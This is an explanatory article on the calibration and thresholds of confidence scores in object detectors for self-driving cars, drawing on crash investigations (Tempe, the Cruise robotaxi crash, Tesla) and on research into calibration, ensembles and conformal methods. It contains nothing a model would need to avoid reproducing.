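The results also give a rough cost ratio. A missing vehicle added about 3.4 times as much to the odds of a collision as a phantom did, and putting 3.4 into the cost formula gives a threshold of 0.23 instead of 0.01. But the simulation had no pedestrians and no following car that could run into one braking for a phantom, and it counted all collisions equally. When the researchers removed or invented the third vehicle in the line, collisions became less likely than with no error. The figure of 3.4 is therefore specific to this crossing, and the ratio for pedestrians is probably much higher.

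### Weighing errors by danger

Average precision gives a missed car the same weight whether it is about to hit the test car or driving away from it. Ceccarelli and Montecchi instead weight each object by its distance, by how close it will pass if nothing changes speed or direction, and by how soon that will happen. Each of the three values x becomes a danger score of 1 − x²/Z², with a minimum of zero, where Z is a limit that the tester chooses. They combine the scores as

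danger = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃).

Suppose the limits are 30 metres for current distance, 20 metres for closest passing distance and 8 seconds for the time until that pass. A car 24 metres away that will pass within 2 metres in 2 seconds gets 0.36, 0.99 and 0.94 on these measures, for a combined value above 0.999. A car at the same distance that is moving away gets only the 0.36 for current distance.

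They applied this to nine detectors with 1,500 combinations of limits. When a detected car had to be within half a metre of its true position, the detectors ranked differently than they did by average precision in 567 combinations. With a limit of 4 metres, the ranking differed in 1,425. The detector with the highest average precision is therefore not necessarily the safest, but the result depends heavily on the chosen limits.

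Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, add that the direction of a position error matters. A box that places a truck slightly too far away is more dangerous than one that places it slightly too near, even if both overlap the truck equally well. Their measure rewards boxes that cover the whole object as seen from the car and don't place it too far away. In earlier simulated drives, the correlation with the collision rate was 0.70 for average precision and 0.93 for a combined score that included their measure.

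Among other proposals, *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) accounts for how long detection takes, and *EPSM* (2025) accounts for how severe a collision would be, which depends on the type of object.

Kaul and colleagues measure the two kinds of error separately because they have different consequences. For a false object, they multiply the average braking it calls for by the time it lasts. For a missed object, they take the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds they set for serious errors. Even the serious group was too large, because the main collision test did not account for lanes. About 90% of the missed cars in that group were outside the self-driving car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side.

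These measures could make the cost formula more realistic, because C_miss differs between boxes. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm for someone about to step into the road, but only as bad as a false alarm for someone behind a fence, the thresholds are 0.01 and 0.5. The measures need hand-labelled objects, so a car can't compute them while driving. It would have to estimate the danger from the same boxes whose reliability it is trying to judge.

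### What safety standards ask for

Three documents set out how a maker should argue that such a system is safe. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a working detector that misses a pedestrian in low sun. Makers who follow it identify the conditions that trigger these failures, test the known ones and argue that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably small.

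ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to machine-learned components in road vehicles. Makers who follow it derive the component's requirements from the safety goals of the whole vehicle, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and keep checking the component in use. UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Makers who follow it write a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence for each claim, and have it independently assessed.

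None of the three sets a maximum miss rate, a calibration error or a confidence threshold, so the maker has to choose and justify these figures. If the maker treats a score of 0.9 as a 90% probability, it needs evidence that this holds for pedestrians, at night and after software updates, not just on average over a test set. If it multiplies the miss rates of a camera and a lidar, it needs evidence that the two fail independently.

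### Systems trained from camera to trajectory

End-to-end systems learn the whole task, from the camera image to the trajectory the car should follow. According to Liao and colleagues, early versions often produced a single trajectory or a series of control commands. Such a system needs no boxes, so there may be no confidence score to check or set a threshold on. More recent research models, such as UniAD and SparseDrive, do produce detections, tracks and maps as intermediate outputs, but training adjusts all the parts together.

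In these newer models, a planner that receives the network's internal features can respond to weak evidence without first accepting or rejecting a box. The woman at 0.20 might make the car slow down a little, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.25 would discard her box. But engineers lose a threshold they could inspect, because the balance between false alarms and misses now depends on the examples and penalties used in training. A displayed score of 0.95 for a pedestrian also doesn't prove that the car braked because of the pedestrian.

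Good detection still matters in an end-to-end system. Liao and colleagues changed SparseDrive's training so that covering the near side of an object counted for more than covering the far side, and the collision rate fell by nearly 30%. The change improved where the boxes were placed without changing what the scores meant. To check whether an end-to-end car responds to pedestrians reliably, testers would have to compare its trajectories with what was on the road, because even perfectly calibrated box scores wouldn't show how the planner uses them.

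## What have track tests and crashes shown?

Carmakers rarely publish confidence scores, so the evidence from track tests and crashes is mostly about how the cars moved. If a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, outsiders usually can't tell whether the detector drew no box, gave the box a low score, or drew a good box that later software ignored. Investigators learned more about two crashes because they had data from inside the car.

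### Changing labels in the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road had street lights but no crosswalk at that point. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The *Vehicle Automation Report* from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, includes a log of how the software labelled the woman and predicted her path.

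| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
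| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software in the Uber test car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The label affected the path that the software predicted for an object. The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was already in the car's way. The software could use an object's earlier positions to predict its movement, but it stopped using them whenever the label changed, so each change made the pedestrian look like a new object that wasn't moving. The label kept alternating for 1.1 seconds, in which someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 1.5 metres.

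For most of this time, the car had enough room to stop. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase the braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 110 metres from the woman when the software first detected her, and still about 50 metres away when it first labelled her a "bicycle".

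At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned a path around her. At 1.2 seconds, when the car was about 22 metres away, it placed her fully in the car's path and detected an emergency. It then held back its planned braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently without need. During the delay, the software was supposed to check that the hazard was real, or the operator was supposed to take over.

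After that second, the software didn't brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Instead, 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from the moment the software detected the emergency, with the braking building up as quickly as Uber later allowed, it would have hit her at roughly 23 mph.

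The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB also blames Uber's poor safety culture, including its weak supervision of operators. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving without fully replacing it.

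After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It then ran the recorded sensor data through the new software and reported that it would have recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is weak evidence about other crashes, because Uber ran the test itself, using the crash that had prompted the changes. Uber also told the NTSB that false alarms hadn't increased without the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

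The published log has no confidence scores, and its labels came from radar and lidar, although the software also used cameras. The crash therefore isn't evidence that a camera detector gave the woman a low score. It does show that detecting a person early isn't enough if the label keeps changing. Even if each of those labels had scored 0.9, the predicted path would still have been wrong.

### Losing track of a person in San Francisco

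On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

The taxi had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, but it stopped tracking her two seconds before hitting her. After that it recognised her only intermittently, and last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. It started to brake because it had detected something in the road ahead, regardless of what it was. If it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, it would have avoided hitting her.

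The software wrongly classified the impact as a hit to the side of the taxi. The taxi stopped, then began to pull over about a twentieth of a second later with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

As in Tempe, the published account contains no confidence scores, so nobody outside Cruise can tell whether a lower threshold would have helped. The general obstacle check made the taxi brake even without a "pedestrian" label, but the software could not infer that someone who had just disappeared in front of the taxi might be under it.

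### Reflective clothing on a test track

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, tested how clothing and lighting affect automatic emergency braking. The IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes how researchers drove three 2023 cars at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The researchers repeated the test with no road lighting, with 10 lux of light on the crosswalk, and with 20 lux, the level the US government recommends.

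The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The Subaru Forester hit it only once, after slowing by more than 80%. The table shows how much speed the Honda and Mazda lost on average with their low beams on.

| Car | Road lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honda | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
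| Honda | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda | none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The reflective strips had the clearest effect, as neither car slowed for them under any lighting, although a human driver can quickly recognise a person from the way the strips move. But reflective material isn't always a problem. On the unlit road, the Mazda slowed more for the reflective jacket than for black clothes. The Honda didn't slow for any outfit there, so only the runs with road lighting show that its response depended on clothing.

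More light didn't always help. With white clothes, the Honda cut its speed by an average of 95% at 10 lux but only 62% at 20 lux. The 62% average could mean the car nearly stopped in some runs and didn't brake in others, or that it slowed moderately every time. On the unlit road, high beams raised the average speed reduction from 0% to 40% for the Honda and from 30% to 68% for the Mazda, but the researchers tried them only with black clothes.

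IIHS doesn't know why the two cars failed to respond to the strips. David Kidd, who led the study, thinks the moving strips probably confused the sensors. A detector trained on ordinary clothing might give a low score to a pattern of bright bands on a dark background, or draw no box. It's also possible that the detector found the dummy, but the tracker failed to confirm it or data from another sensor conflicted with the detection. The test measured only the braking, so it can't show which explanation is right.

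A car that does well in one night test may do badly in another. In its earlier night-time rating, IIHS gave the CR-V "advanced", one grade below the Forester's "superior". The dummies in that rating wore black shirts and blue trousers. Clothing alone probably doesn't explain the difference in the CR-V's results, since it also did badly in the new test when the dummy wore black.

Three models are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but the Forester's results show that a production car could handle these conditions at 25 mph.

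### Does emergency braking prevent crashes?

Automatic emergency braking helps on real roads despite these failures. According to IIHS, earlier research found that systems with pedestrian detection reduce the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27%. But the effect is negligible on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

The reduction in deaths may therefore be smaller than 27%. Suppose a quarter of pedestrian crashes, but three quarters of pedestrian deaths, happen on dark roads where the system has no effect. To prevent 27% of all pedestrian crashes, the system would have to prevent 36% of those that happen elsewhere. If it also prevented 36% of the deaths elsewhere, total deaths would fall by only 9%.

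The difference between light and dark fits the night-time image tests, in which detectors missed more people. This doesn't prove that low scores cause the difference, because traffic may also be faster on dark roads, and a person may enter the headlights too late for the car to stop. The 27% also describes complete systems, so it includes pedestrians whom a detector found but whose boxes scored below a threshold the maker had set to prevent false alarms.

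### What will the US require?

In the US, the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians, on all new light vehicles. The deadline is still in the future. In one of the rule's tests, a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction, like the woman behind the van in the earlier example.

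The systems must respond to pedestrians at speeds up to 45 mph, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). That is much harder than at the 25 mph used in the clothing test, because with the same braking force a car needs 3.2 times the distance to stop from 45 mph, not counting reaction time.

The delay NHTSA proposed in November 2026 would move the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, with an extra year for small manufacturers. Almost all new light vehicles already have some form of emergency braking, but in the agency's preliminary tests, systems on 2025 models didn't consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay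 unnecessary and said it endangers all road users.

The 2029 deadline remains in place unless NHTSA adopts the proposed delay, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. A court challenge to the rule is also on hold. The braking tests measure whether the car avoids the collision, so a system could pass them even if its confidence scores are badly calibrated.

### Tesla: braking for nothing and missing what is there

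Federal investigations of Tesla are especially relevant to camera detectors because the company began dropping radar from its driver assistance in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras. The most advanced version of this system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, changes lanes and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it at all times.

NHTSA closed its phantom-braking investigation with *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which concluded that the braking posed little danger. Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many complaints described sunny weather and shadows on the road. The investigation found no collisions.

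After including Tesla's own records and removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents, far more than the number of owners who had complained to the agency. That is one incident for every 27 cars in the investigation. Some of the data also matched the timing of Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

Shadows are a plausible cause of false detections, and radar could have helped to reject them. But NHTSA published no scores or boxes, so some of the braking may have had nothing to do with the detector. The agency doesn't say whether Tesla's software updates in early 2022 raised a threshold, improved the detector or made the car respond more gently. If Tesla raised a threshold, the detector might also have missed more real objects.

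A second investigation, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers the opposite failure. The agency is reviewing crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. By March 2026, it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the person killed was a pedestrian.

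FSD has a separate program that is meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it failed to detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These crashes are good evidence that FSD misses vehicles, though the agency doesn't say whether the detector had drawn low-scoring boxes around them.

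Tesla started work on an update to the warning program in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led the company to report too few crashes.

In March 2026, the agency upgraded this investigation to an engineering analysis, the step that usually comes before a recall. It covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and was one of three federal investigations of FSD under way at the time, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

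The agency has since asked for the kind of data that is missing from the other cases. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent in July, it asks Tesla

- what confidence value triggers a warning to the driver,
- how often the visibility program was right and wrong, with false alarms and misses counted separately,
- whether Tesla changed its thresholds to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether this led to more misses.

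These questions are mostly about the program that judges visibility, not the confidence scores of pedestrian boxes, but they concern the same trade-off between false alarms and misses. The letter set a deadline of 12 August 2026, but Tesla can ask the agency to keep business information confidential, so the answers may never become public.

### The death in Vallejo

On 22 October 2026, at about 2:35 a.m., a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old man who was crossing a freeway on foot in Vallejo, California. Barmann (2026) reports in *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* that the driver told police FSD was on. The California Highway Patrol reviewed the car's video and said the car was travelling at 70 mph. The video showed the car braking and steering left, but its right front corner still hit the man. At least one other vehicle then hit him.

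As of 5 November, the headline's claim that the car was in "Self-Driving Mode" rested mainly on the driver's statement, according to *特斯拉美国FSD再陷致命事故* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The police had not published a check of the car's data or decided who was at fault. They hadn't cited the driver, though prosecutors could still bring charges.

The published description of the video also leaves open whether the software or the driver braked. If the software braked, it must have detected the man or some obstacle, perhaps too late, but if the driver did, the detector may have missed him completely. A car braking from 70 mph at 7 m/s² takes about 70 metres to stop, even with no reaction time, so after a correct detection at 50 metres the car could have slowed but not stopped in time.

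Barmann also reports that in 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over a woman killed by a car using FSD on an Arizona freeway in 2023. This is probably the fatal crash in the visibility investigation. The settlement removed one way the car's data could have become public.

In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (November 2026) reported on three further deadly US crashes in which one of Tesla's systems was reportedly on. A system being on during a crash doesn't establish that it caused the crash. The federal records are partly redacted, so outsiders can't examine what the system's detector returned.

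### How typical are these crashes?

Individual crashes can't show how often a system fails, because they leave out the people it avoided. Measuring that requires the number of crashes per mile. Uber's records, which the NTSB reviewed, provide only part of this information. Between September 2016 and March 2018, they list 37 crashes and incidents involving test cars in automated mode, not counting the Tempe crash. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them. The test car hit something in only two. In one, it struck a bent post marking a bicycle lane, and in the other, it struck a parked car after the operator had taken over to avoid oncoming traffic. In the remaining two, a passing pedestrian damaged a stationary test car.

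No test car hit a pedestrian in these incidents, but that doesn't prove that the cars were better than human drivers at avoiding people. The counts don't include the distance driven, so they can't be used to calculate a rate, and each car had an operator to take over when necessary.

The record doesn't measure camera scores either, because Uber's cars also carried lidar and radar. A car could still stop for a pedestrian to whom its camera detector gave a score of 0.2.

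## Can the scores be made trustworthy?

Remedies for unreliable scores range from a formula with one constant to several detectors running side by side. A remedy may make the scores match how often boxes are correct without recovering any missed pedestrians. It may also work well on the streets where its designers tested it but fail in fog or in another city.

### Correcting a finished detector

Post-hoc calibration leaves the detector unchanged and passes each score through a correction function. Engineers run the detector on labelled images kept out of training, record each box's score and whether the box was correct, and choose the function that best fits those results. Three functions are common. In the formulas, z is the logit and σ is the sigmoid function.

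- Temperature scaling divides every logit by one constant, so the new score is σ(z / T). A T above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5.
- Platt scaling also shifts the logit. The new score is σ(a × z + b), where a can't be negative.
- Isotonic regression has no fixed formula. Among all functions that never decrease, it picks the one with the smallest squared error between corrected scores and outcomes, as *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) explains.

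The 200 boxes from the earlier calibration example show the difference. Half score 0.90 (a logit of 2.20) and are right 80% of the time, and the other half score 0.50 (a logit of 0) and are right 60% of the time.

| Correction | Boxes that scored 0.90 | Boxes that scored 0.50 | D-ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 1.58 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Platt scaling, a = 0.45, b = 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
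| Isotonic regression | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |

Temperature scaling can't help the lower group, because a score of 0.50 has a logit of zero, and zero divided by any T is still zero. Isotonic regression sets each group's corrected score to its precision, unless that would give a higher-scoring group a lower corrected score. If another 100 boxes scored 0.60 but only 50 were right, it would give them and the boxes at 0.50 the same corrected score, 0.55. The zero errors in the table are for the boxes used for fitting, and new images would show some error.

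None of these functions can lift a lower-scoring box above a higher-scoring one. The Platt correction in the table would raise the woman behind the van from 0.20 to 0.45 and lower the man in the advertisement from 0.95 to 0.85. (The 0.45 is a guess, since the example contains no boxes below 0.50.) She would now pass a threshold of 0.25, but so would every box that used to score above about 0.03. Engineers could have kept the same boxes by lowering the original threshold to about 0.03. Post-hoc calibration helps engineers make an informed choice of threshold, but it can't add a box for a pedestrian the detector missed.

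### Calibrating during training

Other methods change the training so that the network's scores are right from the start. Neumann, Zisserman and Vedaldi designed relaxed softmax for pedestrian detection in 2018. As Küppers and colleagues describe it, the network gets one extra output, which multiplies the logits. If the logits are 2 for "pedestrian" and 1 and 0 for the other classes, "pedestrian" normally scores 0.67. An extra output of 0.5 lowers that score to 0.51, and an extra output of 2 raises it to 0.87. This is temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each box, so it can change how the boxes rank by score.

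In 2023, Munir and colleagues published two further methods. To bring confidence closer to precision, BPC adds a penalty during training when correct boxes score low or wrong boxes score high. Cal-DETR is for DETR-type detectors, which refine their predictions over several layers. It uses variation between those layers to estimate uncertainty and shrinks the class logits accordingly.

Both appeared to beat post-hoc calibration until Kuzucu and colleagues repeated the comparison. The table shows their results for Deformable DETR on COCO, counting boxes that score above 0.30.

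| Method | D-ECE |
| --- | --- |
| No correction | 12.8% |
| BPC | 9.8% |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7% |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on COCO images | 1.3% |
| Platt scaling, fitted on COCO images | 0.9% |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on Objects365 images | 14.2% |

The last row explains much of the earlier verdict. Previous papers had fitted their post-hoc corrections on Objects365, a different collection of everyday photographs, before testing them on COCO. Corrections fitted this way gave worse results than no correction.

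The researchers found another weak comparison on Cityscapes, a set of street images. Earlier papers had trained their detectors for 50 passes through the data, as is usual for COCO, although Cityscapes has only about 3,000 training images to COCO's 118,000. Kuzucu and colleagues trained four times as long and on larger images. The plain detector's D-ECE fell from 13.8% to 2.9%, while Cal-DETR's fell from 8.4% to 4.0%. Much of the miscalibration that Cal-DETR seemed to correct therefore came from too little training. Training longer on larger images also improved detection, which rescaling the scores cannot do, and raised the plain detector's average precision from 26.8 to 36.1.

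Post-hoc calibration can go wrong because most of a detector's boxes score near zero, and they dominate the fit unless engineers leave them out. This matters especially for DETR, since Park and colleagues show that it does best in training by giving each object one well-calibrated box and pushing the scores of all the others close to zero. Kuzucu and colleagues therefore discard the low scores before fitting a separate function for each class. On Cityscapes, where they compared scores with overlap, the error was 20.3% for the uncalibrated detector and 20.9% after scaling all scores with a single temperature. Leaving out low scores and treating each class separately reduced the error to 12.7%. Platt scaling, which adds a shift, reduced it to 9.6%, and isotonic regression reduced it to 9.0%.

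These are averages over groups of boxes, and the scores of individual boxes improve far less. On COCO, isotonic regression cut the group error from 12.7% to 7.7%, but the average gap between a single box's score and its overlap fell only from 27.1 to 23.1 percentage points.

Research since then has mostly supported the 2024 result. *Query2Uncertainty* tested Cal-DETR on a camera detector that draws boxes in three dimensions. Cal-DETR raised the D-ECE slightly, from 8.6% to 9.3%, while isotonic regression lowered it to 3.0%. The test is a bit harsh because Cal-DETR was designed for flat images. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) accepts the finding and concludes that calibration during training is worthwhile only if it targets something that rescaling can't recover afterwards. It proposes targeting the rule for which boxes count as correct. The paper replaces overlap as the measure for people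 who appear tiny in a drone's infrared images, because overlap is so erratic there that the training labels become unreliable. It considers overlap stable enough for cameras on vehicles. That seems optimistic for distant pedestrians, whose boxes can count as wrong after an error of a few pixels.

### Does a correction hold in fog?

Kuzucu and colleagues fitted their corrections on clear Cityscapes images and then tested them on copies with artificial fog. On the foggy images, isotonic regression made the scores match the detector's performance more closely, reducing the calibration error from 18.5% to 10.0%, but it did not improve detection. Their combined measure of misses, false detections and loose boxes was about 57% in clear weather. In fog, it was 69.4% without the correction and 69.5% with it.

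The correction didn't help in a test with a larger change of scene either. Isotonic regression fitted on COCO raised the error on Objects365's everyday photographs from 16.4% to 17.2%. Temperature scaling and similar methods rely on the fitting images resembling those in use, and Deshmukh and colleagues note that correcting scores without labels from the new place is difficult.

They also describe how bad scores can harm a detector that is adapting to a new city. Many adaptation methods let the detector label images from that city and then train on the boxes with high scores. If the scores are wrong, confident false detections become training labels, and real objects with low scores are left out of the training.

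### Using the size and position of the box

A correction can take in more than the score. Küppers and colleagues extended Platt scaling to

σ(w₀z + w₁x + w₂y + w₃w + w₄h + c),

where x and y give the centre of the box, w and h are its width and height, and the weights w₀ to w₄ and the constant c come from held-out images. A more elaborate version lets the inputs interact, so that it can treat a small box at the edge of the image differently from a small box in the middle. As the earlier figures showed, box data improved the scores of SSD much more than those of Faster R-CNN.

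*Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) points out that these corrections can also change which objects the car detects. In the earlier example, boxes scoring 0.5 were right 70% of the time if they were small and 40% if they were large. With equal numbers of each, a correction based on the score alone has to give every box 0.55, and a threshold of 0.6 discards them all. A correction that also uses size gives the small boxes 0.7 and the large ones 0.4, so the same threshold keeps the small ones. This would recover some distant pedestrians without adding many false detections. But the effect is probably modest, since Gilg and colleagues gained little average precision by correcting for box size. The correction would also need refitting for a camera with a different lens, because the same person would have a different height in pixels.

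The program by Taylor and colleagues, mentioned earlier, goes further by estimating each box's chance of being real from 68 inputs, including the score, the crowding around the box, its overlap with stronger boxes and some of the detector's internal features. On BDD100K images that the researchers hadn't used for fitting, the calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. That figure makes the program look more accurate than it is, because most boxes score near zero and are easy to get right. The program's estimates for foggy images were also too low.

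### Adjusting to unfamiliar inputs

*Query2Uncertainty* tries to make the correction itself respond to strange scenes. The method works on DETR-like detectors, in which each slot that may output a box carries 256 numbers describing what it has found. After training, a second model learns which combinations of these numbers are typical of correct detections. On the road, it gives each slot a familiarity value f, measured as the distance from the average in standard deviations. The temperature for that slot becomes

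T × (1 + γ × tanh(k × f)),

where engineers fit T and k on held-out images. The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so familiarity can change the temperature only by a share of up to γ.

Suppose T is 1.5 and γ is 0.5. A box with an original score of 0.95 drops to 0.88 if its features are of average familiarity, and to 0.79 if they are so unfamiliar that the temperature reaches its maximum of 2.25. A score of 0.20 rises to 0.28 in the first case and 0.35 in the second, because a higher temperature pulls every score towards 0.5.

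The table shows the D-ECE of the version that did best with cameras, which uses isotonic regression to fit its function to a weighted sum of score and familiarity. The damaged images had effects such as snow or excessive brightness. For the last row, the researchers trained and corrected the detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore.

| Test images | No correction | Isotonic regression | With familiarity |
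| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 8.6% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Damaged | 13.0% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| New city | 10.1% | 5.1% | 3.6% |

The paper argues that ordinary corrections fail when conditions change, but in its own results one of them, isotonic regression, still removed over 40% of the error on damaged images. Familiarity added almost no improvement on those images. It helped considerably in Singapore, without needing any labels from that city, so it is the most promising correction for a car that travels to new places. It doesn't recover missed people, though. In the main test, the detector's mean average precision was 38.3 before the correction and 38.4 after.

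### What disagreement between detectors reveals

An ensemble is a group of detectors that process the same scene. Detectors trained from different random starting weights usually produce similar outputs for anything the training images showed clearly. Their outputs may differ for an unfamiliar object, and this difference is a warning that a single confidence score can't provide.

To combine the detectors, software groups their overlapping boxes and merges the scores. Suppose one detector in five gives the advertisement 0.95 and the others draw no box. Averaging over only the detectors that drew a box gives 0.95, while averaging over all five gives 0.19. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) averages over all detectors for this reason. But the same rule would also give 0.19 to a real pedestrian whom only one detector had found, at 0.95.

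Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how often detectors make up for one another's errors in a driving simulator. The table gives the share of cases, counting both real objects and false detections, that at least one detector handled correctly and the share that all of them did.

| System | At least one correct | All correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
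| YOLOv8n alone | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 90.4% | 72.5% |
| Five detectors of different designs | 95.6% | 62.8% |
| YOLOv8n on images from five cameras | 90.3% | 68.7% |

Five different detectors were all wrong on 4.4% of the cases, and no voting rule can correct an error that all of them make. If each detector had erred independently at YOLOv8n's rate of 19.4%, all five would have been wrong on only about 0.03% of the cases.

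Similar detectors share more errors. YOLOv5n and YOLOv8n together covered 84.5% of cases, whereas YOLOv8n and FCOS, a detector from another family, covered 92.2%. Two networks trained on the same photographs may both have had too few examples of people crouching beside a car, and both miss a person who is 11 pixels tall. Their agreement that nothing is there then looks the same as it would on an empty road. In the stop-sign test by Vassilev and colleagues, five detectors failed this way, all scoring a half-hidden sign near zero.

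The coverage figures are also upper limits, since software could reach 95.6% only if it knew which detector to believe each time. Actual voting achieved a mean average precision of at most 0.609 in this series, using four detectors and requiring at least half to agree. YOLOv8n alone reached 0.522 and RetinaNet alone reached 0.588, so replacing YOLOv8n with RetinaNet would have brought most of the gain with a fraction of the computation. Requiring all five detectors to agree lowered the result to 0.410.

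Ensembles don't guarantee calibrated scores either. *Query2Uncertainty* combined six copies of its camera detector, each trained from different random starting weights. Calibration error (D-ECE) rose from 8.6% to 9.1%, and mean average precision dropped from 38.3 to 33.2, because the merging step lumped neighbouring objects together. A better merging rule might avoid that loss, but the researchers tried several without success.

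### Thresholds with a guaranteed miss rate

Conformal methods begin with the error rate that engineers are willing to accept and work back to a threshold. They don't need the scores to be probabilities. To limit misses with a method called conformal risk control, engineers

1. choose the largest acceptable average share of missed objects, α,
2. run the detector on n labelled images and calculate, for each possible threshold t, the share of objects missed in each image and the average of those shares, R(t),
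3. use the highest threshold for which (n × R(t) + 1) / (n + 1) is no more than α.

With 99 images and an α of 20%, the average share missed in those images must be at most 19/99, or 19.2%. The extra 1 in the formula is a safety margin, representing a hypothetical 100th image in which the detector misses everything.

The method guarantees that the expected share of missed objects in a new image is at most α. This holds for any detector and any number of calibration images, as long as some threshold meets the condition. But the new image has to come from the same source as the calibration images, because the proof depends on it being no more likely to be difficult than any of them. This is true if all 100 images are random draws from one collection.

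The guarantee applies to an average over images and objects. A detector that misses 10% of adults and 60% of children can still meet a 20% limit on misses if children are rare enough. Changing the threshold also can't recover a person the detector never drew a box around. In the night tests by Taylor and colleagues, more than a tenth of objects had no matching box even at the lowest threshold, so no threshold can guarantee a miss rate of 10% in those conditions. Engineers who ask for that rate will learn that the detector isn't good enough.

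Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to the threshold, the size of the boxes and the labels in turn in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*. They set the threshold on 2,500 COCO images and tested it on another 2,500. With a limit of 2%, the measured error for DETR was 1.8%, but the software kept 18.9 boxes per image, while COCO images contain about seven objects on average. The 2% isn't quite a miss rate, because the rule for setting the threshold only requires as many boxes as there are objects and doesn't check that they match. A false detection on a poster can therefore offset a missed pedestrian in the count.

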